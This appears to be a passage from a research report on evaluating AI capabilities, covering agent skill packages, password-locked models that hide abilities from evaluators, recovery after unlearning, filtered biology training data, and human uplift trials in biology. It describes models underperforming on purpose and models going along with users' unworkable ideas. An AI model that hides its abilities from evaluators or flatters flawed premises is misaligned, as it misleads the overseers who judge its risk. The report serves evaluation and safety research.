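With only the public collection, Claude's gain fell from 15.8 points to 3.0, and the other two models scored slightly lower than with no packages. Search is part of the problem. *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark of 16,129 public packages, also found that even the best ready-made search model performed poorly. But agents often failed to open good packages they already had. When the SkillsBench packages were ready to use, Claude opened all of them in only 49% of runs. Its score rose to 55.4% when Liu and colleagues told it to load them all.

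Li and colleagues concluded that finding packages is usually not the main obstacle. They counted an agent as having found packages if it opened at least one during a run, which happened in 46% to 99% of runs, depending on the combination. An agent can open one package and still miss the one it needs most.

A person who chooses the package can avoid much of this loss. Cheng and colleagues had a separate model rank public packages for 23 tasks, then gave the agent the top-ranked one. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 36.2% with no package, 42.0% with the public package and 49.3% with the SkillsBench package. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a different harness, scored 29.0%, 40.6% and 44.9%. For these two models, the public package gave roughly half to three-quarters of the benefit of the SkillsBench package. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, did worse with the public package than with none.

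Agents can also improve packages that other people wrote. Liu and colleagues had Claude try the task, judge which of the packages it had found were useful, and combine them into new ones. Its score rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the SkillsBench packages. Without them, it fell from 38.4% to 37.9%. Claude could adapt good packages to the task but couldn't make up for a lack of them. Some of the 8-point rise may come from having already tried the task once.

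### Tasks chosen because packages help

Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which packages made no measurable difference, and asked contributors for tasks that were much easier with packages. They also chose packages from the top quarter for quality, with an average score of 10.1 out of 12. These choices make sense for a benchmark that compares how well agents use good packages, but they probably make the 16.6-point average too high as an estimate of how much packages help in ordinary work.

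Liu and colleagues also argue that some of the packages fit their tasks too closely. One task asks the agent to identify days of flooding at river measuring stations. Its three packages explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days, which is nearly a full solution. A hydrologist who does this every week might well have such notes, but someone doing it for the first time wouldn't. However, *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that other SkillsBench packages missed the hard part of the task and covered things agents could already do.

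Han and colleagues avoided this selection by starting from the packages. They took 98 public packages for software engineering, used a model to write ten tasks from each one's contents, and ran four combinations of model and harness on the tasks, with and without the package. The average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. They found no statistically significant effect for 92 of the 98 packages.

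A few packages made a large difference. One about managing a program's settings raised scores by 17.7 points, mainly by getting agents to use a standard software library they otherwise left out half the time. Another lowered scores by 17.0 points. Agents sometimes copied a package's template even when it conflicted with the task. In one case, the agent put its files in the template's folder instead of the one the task specified, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5%.

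The near-zero average is compatible with SkillsBench's results. Software engineering was already among the fields with the smallest gains in SkillsBench, and models have seen a great deal of it in training. Han and colleagues' task descriptions also spelled out the criteria for success, which may have given agents some of the information in the packages. Their packages were closer to what a user would download than SkillsBench's carefully chosen ones were.

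Terminal-Bench 2.0 is another useful check because it tests general command-line work and wasn't designed with packages in mind. When Liu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 search the public collection, its score rose from 57.7% to 61.4%, and to 65.5% when it also rewrote what it found. Searching raised Kimi K2.5's score by 4.0 points and lowered Qwen3.5-397B's by half a point. These results are a better guide than SkillsBench to what an agent gains from public packages on ordinary tasks, but the SkillsBench gains are probably closer to what a user with an expert's procedure for the task would see.

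## Whether supplied material reveals an ability or adds one

The expert-written procedures in SkillsBench raised agents' scores by about 17 points, but the size of the gain doesn't show whether the procedures revealed an ability or added one. They revealed an ability if the agents could already do the work and only needed pointing to the right method, and added one if they contained facts that the agents had never learned.

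Evaluators need different tests for abilities a model already has and abilities that supplied material adds. If an ability is already in the model's weights, they can bring it out by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, without guessing what users will put in their prompts. Such fine-tuning won't uncover knowledge the model lacks. If a task depends on an unpublished laboratory protocol, evaluators have to supply that protocol, or something like it, to see whether the model can do the task with it. The evidence suggests that worked examples mostly reveal abilities and documents mostly add them, though there are exceptions to both.

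### Possessing an ability and showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it answer well, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. An ability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know the prompt that would bring it out.

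Whether supplied text reveals an ability or adds one depends on the model as well as the text. If the chemistry student adds a reminder to correct for dilution, she reveals an ability in a model that knows how to make the correction but overlooked it. A model that never learned how dilution affects concentration can't use the reminder. It would need a page explaining the effect, which would give the first model no new ability.

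The definition also covers only what prompts can do. Someone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, which may bring out abilities that no prompt would.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

Researchers know of few natural cases in which a model can do something but doesn't when asked, so Greenblatt and colleagues created some. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They then tried different methods of recovering the ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could tell how much of the ability each method failed to recover, which nobody can know for an ordinary model.

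They mainly tried fine-tuning on solved problems. Unlike demonstrations, which stay in the prompt, these training examples changed the model's weights.

| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | What fine-tuning on good examples recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Nearly all of the ability, most of it from very few examples |
| MATH problems | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Nearly all of the ability, most of it from very few examples |
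| Explaining errors in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | A quick improvement that stopped well short of the full ability |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Nearly all of the ability, but only after a few hundred examples |

On tasks with long answers, a single training example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solved problem is far too little to teach a model to program, so a model that improves that sharply must have had most of the ability already. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

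Fine-tuning on 512 solved problems from one branch of a subject usually recovered as much of the hidden ability as fine-tuning on problems from every branch, even when the researchers had locked the branches with different passwords. Evaluators may therefore be able to avoid writing solutions to the most hazardous tasks. But fine-tuning on a subject outside the locked ones was not very effective, so if a model underperformed only on a dangerous subject, training it on a harmless one might leave the ability hidden.

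Poor examples were a bigger problem. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote the training solutions, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often performed far worse than they could with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model is better at a task than the people or models that write its training examples.

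Evaluators without good examples can let the model make many attempts and train it on the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors. It worked less well in maths, because a model imitating Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

### What prompts bring out

Most users can change only the prompt, and the password experiments provide little evidence about what prompting alone can achieve. For the multiple-choice questions, Greenblatt and colleagues put a correctly solved question in the prompt and trained the locked model to answer badly anyway. They also made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts, so they consider their models poorly suited to testing prompting methods.

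*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares prompting with fine-tuning and also tests activation steering, in which researchers adjust a model's internal signals while it answers. Some of the models had ordinary password locks, and others had a tougher lock based on circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen material.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the more resistant kind. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

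Evaluators who rely on prompts can therefore miss an ability, but users who rely on prompts can miss it too. If a model still scores low after a thorough search for good prompts, the score may be a fair estimate of what people will get when they can reach the model only through a company's website. The score may be far too low for people who can download the weights, because they aren't limited to prompts.

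Studies of unlearning also show that prompts can fail where fine-tuning succeeds. Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to two open models, Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B. One method lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the training settings. Brief fine-tuning on that text brought it back to about 77%.

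That recovery alone doesn't prove that the model still had the knowledge, since the fine-tuning could have taught it again. But Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unrelated text also helped the model recover, though more slowly. Unrelated text can't teach a model the missing facts, so at least some of them must have survived the unlearning.

When the researchers made many removal requests one after another, some models got much worse at everything, including what they were supposed to keep. Five demonstrations taken from the removed material did not restore these models' performance, but brief fine-tuning did. A damaged model may be unable to learn much from any prompt, so this result is weak evidence about how an undamaged model would respond to good examples or documents.

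### How artificial hiding differs from ordinary underperformance

A password-locked model follows a simple rule about when to do badly, but an ordinary model's underperformance can depend on the prompt in more complicated ways. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated.

Natural abilities may also be harder to bring out. The researchers had trained their models specifically to do the hidden task well, which probably made the ability easier to recover. They tested part of this concern with toy models of 18 million parameters, which learned to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the ability as models that got the lock afterwards. The number of examples was still small,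 but evaluators who stop after a handful could miss an ability.

On the other hand, ordinary models have not been trained to ignore helpful examples. The fruit-grid puzzle is a more natural case because its models had no artificial lock. Demonstrations got them to use a layout they had already worked out, which supports the idea that demonstrations reveal abilities, although the puzzle is unlike most real work.

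### Knowledge that isn't in the weights

Even if developers removed a piece of knowledge from a model perfectly, users might still be able to restore its use through the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *UnUnlearning* with a model that has lost the concept of a tiger but still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped". If a user explains in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Developers could also remove the concept of stripes, but that would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

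Their argument applies equally to a model that never learned about tigers. They conclude that removing knowledge isn't enough and that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They offer no experiments, and a tiger is an easy case. The user has to have the missing explanation and the model has to be able to combine it with what it knows, and both get harder as the missing knowledge gets more complicated.

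In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested models that had never learned about hazardous biology. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on a full set of documents and others on the same set with text about that subject filtered out. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The models were otherwise the same, so differences between them should come from the filtering.

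The researchers measured the effect with questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The table gives scores from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for one of the models. EleutherAI is the non-profit research group that led the project. Guessing would give about 25% in each column.

| Model | Biology, with the options shown | Biology, with each answer judged separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
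|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter, then a looser one late in training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and further protective training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

Filtering removed much of the biology knowledge and barely affected the rest. The filtered models scored above 25% when given the answer options, perhaps because models can often rule out wrong options even when they can't produce the right answer.

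### The same questions with the book open

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the prompt could replace the missing knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the questions with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but with the abstract it scored almost as well as the unfiltered model. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because models do best when they can combine what they read with what they already know.

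Solved examples helped much less. In a separate test, the researchers put 16 questions and their answers in the prompt, but no passage about the new question. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model given the same examples. The two tests used different questions, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the results fit the idea that examples can't supply facts they don't contain.

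The open-book test also requires only a very easy use of a document. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially given the abstract, so the supplied material contained the answer, which is leakage. The high score shows only that a model can read about a subject it never studied. Planning an experiment from the same abstract would be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone who can look up the passage can read it without the model, which limits the uplift.

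The models with circuit breaking, by contrast, did poorly even with the abstract in the prompt, because their training had disrupted how they process the subject. But when the researchers trained them further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, their biology scores rose again, while the filtered models' scores didn't. Since the articles had nothing to do with the hazardous biology, a rise after such training suggests that the model already had the knowledge, and no rise suggests that it lacks it.

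Fine-tuning the filtered models on the relevant papers for about 300 million tokens improved their scores, but they remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's. For a single question, putting one abstract in the prompt nearly closed the gap. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning, even with a large collection of relevant papers, could therefore underestimate what a user with the right page can do.

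This problem may get worse. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that suppress the unwanted knowledge, and tested the method on medicine. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. If developers adopt such methods, a model could resist an evaluator's fine-tuning and still make good use of a document.

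O'Brien and colleagues also see a benefit when a model can get certain knowledge only from the prompt. A company could leave hazardous biology knowledge out of its model's weights and give only trusted users access to a database containing it. This would limit other users only if they couldn't find the same documents elsewhere.

### How well models learn from new material

Finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than learning a new system from its manual. CL-bench, the benchmark on which scores fell as the material got longer, tests this kind of learning. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts prepare 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The experts invented some of the content, such as the laws of a fictional country. In other cases, they altered real information or chose subjects too obscure or recent for models to know well.

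A model solved fewer than 1% of the CL-bench tasks without the supplied material. With it, the ten models tested in the original study solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Almost all of GPT-5.1's score, about 23 points, is therefore context gain. CL-bench is better evidence than the open-book biology test that documents can add an ability, because its tasks usually require the model to apply the material and not just find a sentence in it.

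It also shows how often models fail to use the material they are given. More than half of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the material, and over 60% misapplied something, with many doing both. One task used the documentation for an imaginary drone-delivery system. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected a command that wasn't in the documentation, but its own plan left out an airspace request that the documentation required.

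The scores may understate the quality of the answers, because an answer has to meet every criterion for its task, and tasks have about 17 criteria on average. Someone who knows the subject might easily fix an answer that misses one, although the same omission could ruin a beginner's result.

Some kinds of material were harder to learn from than others. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks that involved applying written laws and regulations, but only 18.1% of those that required finding patterns in data or reasoning about a simulated environment. Raw measurements may therefore help less than a document that states the conclusion. This may depend on the kind of data, since GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the data tasks based on experiments.

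Scores have risen slowly. *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026), by the AllSpark Team, reports 27.6% for Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Kimi K3. Its comparison doesn't include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better. *Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026) gives 28.1% as the best reported result, which GPT-5.1 achieved with a method that first works out the requirements for an answer, then drafts, checks and repairs it.

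*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve other methods and found limited gains over simply putting all the material in the prompt. It also examined specification items, which are the requirements an answer has to meet, and traced 95.5% of them to the task or the material. A user who supplies a complete document can therefore still get a bad answer.

Developers can improve a model's ability to use supplied documents without teaching it many new facts. The AllSpark Team trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on about 10,000 questions about public documents. Its CL-bench score rose from 13.7% to 24.6%, while its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.9% to 20.4%. A developer that compared the two versions only on factual recall would see no reason for concern, even though a user with a good document would get much more from the new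 version.

### Demonstrations, documents and procedures

The evidence favours the view that demonstrations on familiar tasks reveal an ability the model already has rather than add one. That would explain why the gains from demonstrations have shrunk as models have learned more in training, and why 16 solved questions couldn't make up for missing biology knowledge. If so, an evaluator who has good training solutions can reasonably fine-tune the model instead of guessing which examples users will supply. Examples that contain new facts, such as the scored sequences in Anthropic's RNA task, are an exception and work more like documents.

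Documents add knowledge when their contents are new to the model, as is usually true of a report on a recently discovered software flaw. A well-known document may add nothing. In one check by the AllSpark Team, a model correctly answered every question about a famous technical standard without being given it. When the team changed the names and numbers in the standard, the model scored almost zero without the document. Evaluators who test only with famous documents could therefore wrongly conclude that supplying documents makes no difference.

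Even a new document helps a model only if the model has the skill to use it. The eight open models that failed when given descriptions of software flaws apparently lacked that skill. Fine-tuning can help evaluators find out whether a model has the skill, but they still have to supply realistic documents to see what the model can do with them.

Supplied procedures can both reveal abilities and add them. A script adds an ability because the agent can run it without knowing how to write it. Written instructions may add facts, such as how a regulator lays out its filings, or just remind the agent of a method it already knows. In SkillsBench, the packages that agents wrote for themselves didn't help, though they should have if reminders explained most of the gain from supplied packages. This suggests that the supplied packages added something the agents lacked, but the evidence is weak because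 some agents never opened the packages they wrote.

An evaluator with limited time should therefore spend less of it collecting textbook examples and more of it obtaining specialist documents and procedures that the model probably hasn't seen but that the users they are worried about could get.

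## What people supply and what they achieve with it

An evaluator can put a specialist's protocol in the prompt, but the score then applies to users who have that protocol and know it is worth using. Real users vary in whether they have it and whether they recognize its value. Two studies from February 2026 followed biology novices as they worked with AI models. In a laboratory, access to models did not significantly change how many novices finished the main tasks. On computer-based tasks, access more than tripled novices' accuracy, but the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Neither study tested whether better documents or examples would have changed the result.

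### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. The group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance in four-hour sessions for eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

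The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three represent the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the trial's main outcome was the share of people who completed all three.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

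The other results mostly favour the AI group slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis planned only after seeing the results, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a fivefold effect is very unlikely.

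The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

### What the novices gave the models

The organisers stated the goal of each task but supplied no protocols, and participants chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Both groups could look up research papers, open textbooks and videos, but they couldn't ask anyone for help or study between sessions. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI models, which covered images and documents. A participant in the AI group could therefore have found a protocol online and pasted it into a model, but nobody received an expert's notes or a solved example.

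Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about six an hour. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. About 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model work out what has gone wrong in an experiment. Hong and colleagues don't report how many people pasted in documents, examples or written instructions, which would have been more useful for judging the effect of supplied material.

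Neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success in cell culture. This suggests that novices would not do better if they gave the model more, but the evidence is weak because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to handle a flask or what healthy cells look like, which text conveys poorly. Some of the most valuable demonstrations in laboratory work may therefore be videos that people watch and never put in a prompt. Adding written examples to a model's test would not capture that help.

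### Novices at a computer

The second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, which required no laboratory skills. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered questions from six of the sets, switching between working with AI and working with the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

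AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, so it's somewhat larger than the ratio of those percentages. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting experiments, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI.

The novices also outscored experts who had no AI on three of the four sets with expert results. On the virology test, for example, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the comparison favors the novices.

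On several of the sets, the novices did not match what the models could do without them.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% for the average model |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert knowledge | 27.8% | 10.7% for the average model, 21.1% for the best |

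The models answered these question sets zero-shot and without documents. On the first two sets, a plain test like those developers run would have greatly overestimated what these novices could achieve. Leaving out material that users would supply causes the opposite error, an underestimate.

Humanity's Last Exam is the only case in the table where people clearly added something, but the result is doubtful. A few participants found some of its questions posted in full online, which may have raised their scores. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data for it early, and only one person attempted each of the 18 questions.

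The novices' main difficulty seems to have been judging the models' answers. Of those with AI, 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that novices sometimes rejected correct answers. Refusals were probably a smaller problem, since about 90% gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Motivation may also have mattered, since most of the people answering the shorter questions were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for good results. Someone with a serious purpose might have worked harder.

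### A task where everyone had the key paper

One of the longer tasks, in virology, comes closest to a test of supplied material. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper that documents the task's method. Novices with the internet alone scored 58.2% and those with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This task was the only one of the eight sets on which AI didn't help.

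Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper was the reason. Participants no longer had to find the method, a task models do well, and only had to interpret it. If they are right, a document can reduce uplift while improving everyone's work, because it also helps people who have no model.

The study can't confirm this explanation, because nobody attempted the task without the paper. Only about 15 people took part, and the task differed from the others in length and difficulty. The instructions for participants also left out a required section, so the researchers had to drop some of the marking criteria. The models working alone didn't receive the paper, but they had web access and found suitable literature themselves.

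Neither study varied the material that people could give the models. Participants in the laboratory trial received no technical documents, while everyone who did that task in the computer-based study received one. Both studies measure the effect of having a model, but not how much more a novice would achieve with a model and an expert's protocol than with a model alone.

### Novices, experts and the people in between

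A novice may not have a good protocol and may not recognise one among search results. An expert may have many protocols and know which work, but needs less help. If these were the only considerations, the people who could supply the best material would gain the least from it, and developers could worry less about leaving such material out of their tests.

The few trials with trained biologists don't fully fit that account. In one that OpenAI published in January 2024, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of 50 experts by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of 50 students by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now a very old model, but there was no sign that the experts benefited less than the students.

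Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. The method was already in the scientific literature. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible mistakes, each of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

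Anthropic also had the model do the task five times as an agent, without human help. These attempts averaged 4.0 mistakes, and all of them scored at least as well as the median biologist using the same model. Even people with doctorates seem to have added little to what the model could do alone, though five attempts are too few to be sure. Anthropic mentions search and research tools in its description of the trial, but no protocols or solved examples for participants.

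Users' contributions can also make the result worse. In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological event. Independent graders found cases in which a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without questioning the premise. A model that does this will do badly with a flawed protocol, and novices are the least likely to notice the flaw.

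Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. One of them warned that this impression may be partly an illusion, because people find it harder to spot mistakes outside their own field. Anthropic's later tests of Mythos 5.1 support that warning, because users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The errors included quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses.

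In the crop-disease exercise with the same model, the plant specialists did slightly better than the generalists because they noticed technical details. For example, they saw that some of the resistance genes acted on connected pathways and could interfere with each other, which the model hadn't flagged. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

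Comparing only novices with experts therefore leaves out an important group, trained scientists working outside their specialty. They need help with the unfamiliar subject, but they can read a technical paper, follow a protocol and recognise an absurd number. They can probably also get good documents through a university library or a colleague. Expert-written packages raised scores by about 17 points for agents that had no human help, and these scientists would be well placed to choose such a package and check the result. No trial here measured what such scientists achieve when they use agents with these packages.

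An organised group can deliberately pair someone who has the documents with someone who is good at using models. In June 2026, Anthropic said it thought Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Such actors are also the most likely to own private protocols and records of failed experiments.

Better material may help less with original work. Experts and generalists who tested Mythos 5.1 both found that it settled on the same design however they prompted it, though unpublished data might still change that.

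### The case for testing people as well as models

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A few months later, novices with o3 and similar models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the laboratory trial argues that benchmarks were good enough while models scored below experts, because a low score helped to rule out danger. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, only a trial with people can show whether anyone can use the models' ability.

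*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests should measure uplift, meaning how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Question sets don't involve a person using the model. Red teaming does, but it usually stops once the model has produced something harmful, without establishing whether the person could act on it or could have found it with a web search.

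Trials can also change what people believe about the risk. Before the laboratory results came out, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were far too high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts. Unlike a benchmark score, a trial result also has a link to harm, because respondents thought that a future trial showing a fivefold effect would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

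Few developers had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reviewed seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. It gave OpenAI no credit for the 2024 trial, perhaps because that trial tested an older model. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, urged the company to expand its evaluations with human participants.

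The case for trials with human participants is strongest for physical work, because someone still has to handle the cells in a laboratory. On a digital task, a novice who interferes with a model's good answer does worse than the model alone, but can avoid this by handing the whole task to an agent. As agents become more capable, the model's own score becomes a better guide to what such a user will get.

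### What trials cost and what they miss

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and concludes that money isn't the main obstacle. Staff and time are scarcer, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

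Even 153 people were too few to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. It would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same kind of statistical test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot with the same two conditions, and Hong and colleagues note that such earlier laboratory studies had involved at most ten people.

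Vaccaro and colleagues argue that small samples are especially dangerous in these trials because missing a real effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want each trial to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. By that standard, the laboratory trial was reasonably informative. Its results made a very large effect unlikely, at least for those participants and models, but did not settle whether AI helped a little.

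Outdated models are now the bigger problem. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants' tools were already out of date when the results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic's trials keep up better with new models because they take only 16 hours of each person's time, but they test only written plans. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard for an expert to carry out.

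METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest using a statistical model to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running a new trial whenever the prediction looks worrying. Both plans accept some delay in getting trial results. METR's post says this is tolerable only if the developer can tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model's weights. A forecast from benchmarks would also miss whatever the benchmarks don't measure, which could include an improvement in how well a model uses documents.

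Trials with experts are even harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new rather than follow an established procedure. METR's post therefore recommends piloting such trials now.

Every ethical trial must also replace the dangerous task with a harmless one. Active Site used a harmless virus, provided the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified, which could make success look easier than it would be for a real attacker. But participants also had only eight weeks, couldn't ask anyone for advice, and used general-purpose chatbots without specialised tools, which could make success look harder. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether results on one harmless task predict results on similar tasks before applying them to a dangerous one. This check would be particularly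 useful for supplied material, because a protocol for a harmless and widely used virus, like other well-known documents, might make little difference to participants, while one for a rarer procedure could matter much more.

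## When a missed gain changes a safety decision

The effect of a missed gain depends on how the developer uses the score to make a decision. Suppose a developer adds strong safeguards to any model that scores at least 60% on a test, and the test leaves out an expert's notes that would have added 17 points. If a model scores 10%, the omission makes no difference, because 27% is still far below 60%. If it scores 50%, the notes would have raised it to 67%, so the developer releases the model without safeguards it should have had.

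### From a low score to a release

A developer that releases a model with light safeguards because the model did badly on dangerous-capability tests is relying on an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

The argument has four steps. The developer chooses a measure of the harm, such as the number of successful attacks on hospital computers in a year. It can't measure this directly, so it picks a proxy task that is safe to run and needs similar skills. It then elicits the best performance it can from the model on the proxy task, and extrapolates from the score to an upper limit on the harm.

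In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through a cybersecurity example. The developer claims that its model can't help someone without security training find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises. To set the pass mark, evaluators estimate how well untrained people and apprentices would do with only internet search, ideally by testing them.

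During elicitation, the testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, so they have to get at least as much out of it as those people would. Barnett and Thiergart set the same condition and think current evaluations don't meet it. Checking the condition requires comparing the documents each side has, as well as their labour and skill. Thirty full-time specialists will usually have more labour and skill than a lone attacker, but if the attacker has a laboratory's private manual that none of the specialists has seen, the specialists' score may still be too low.

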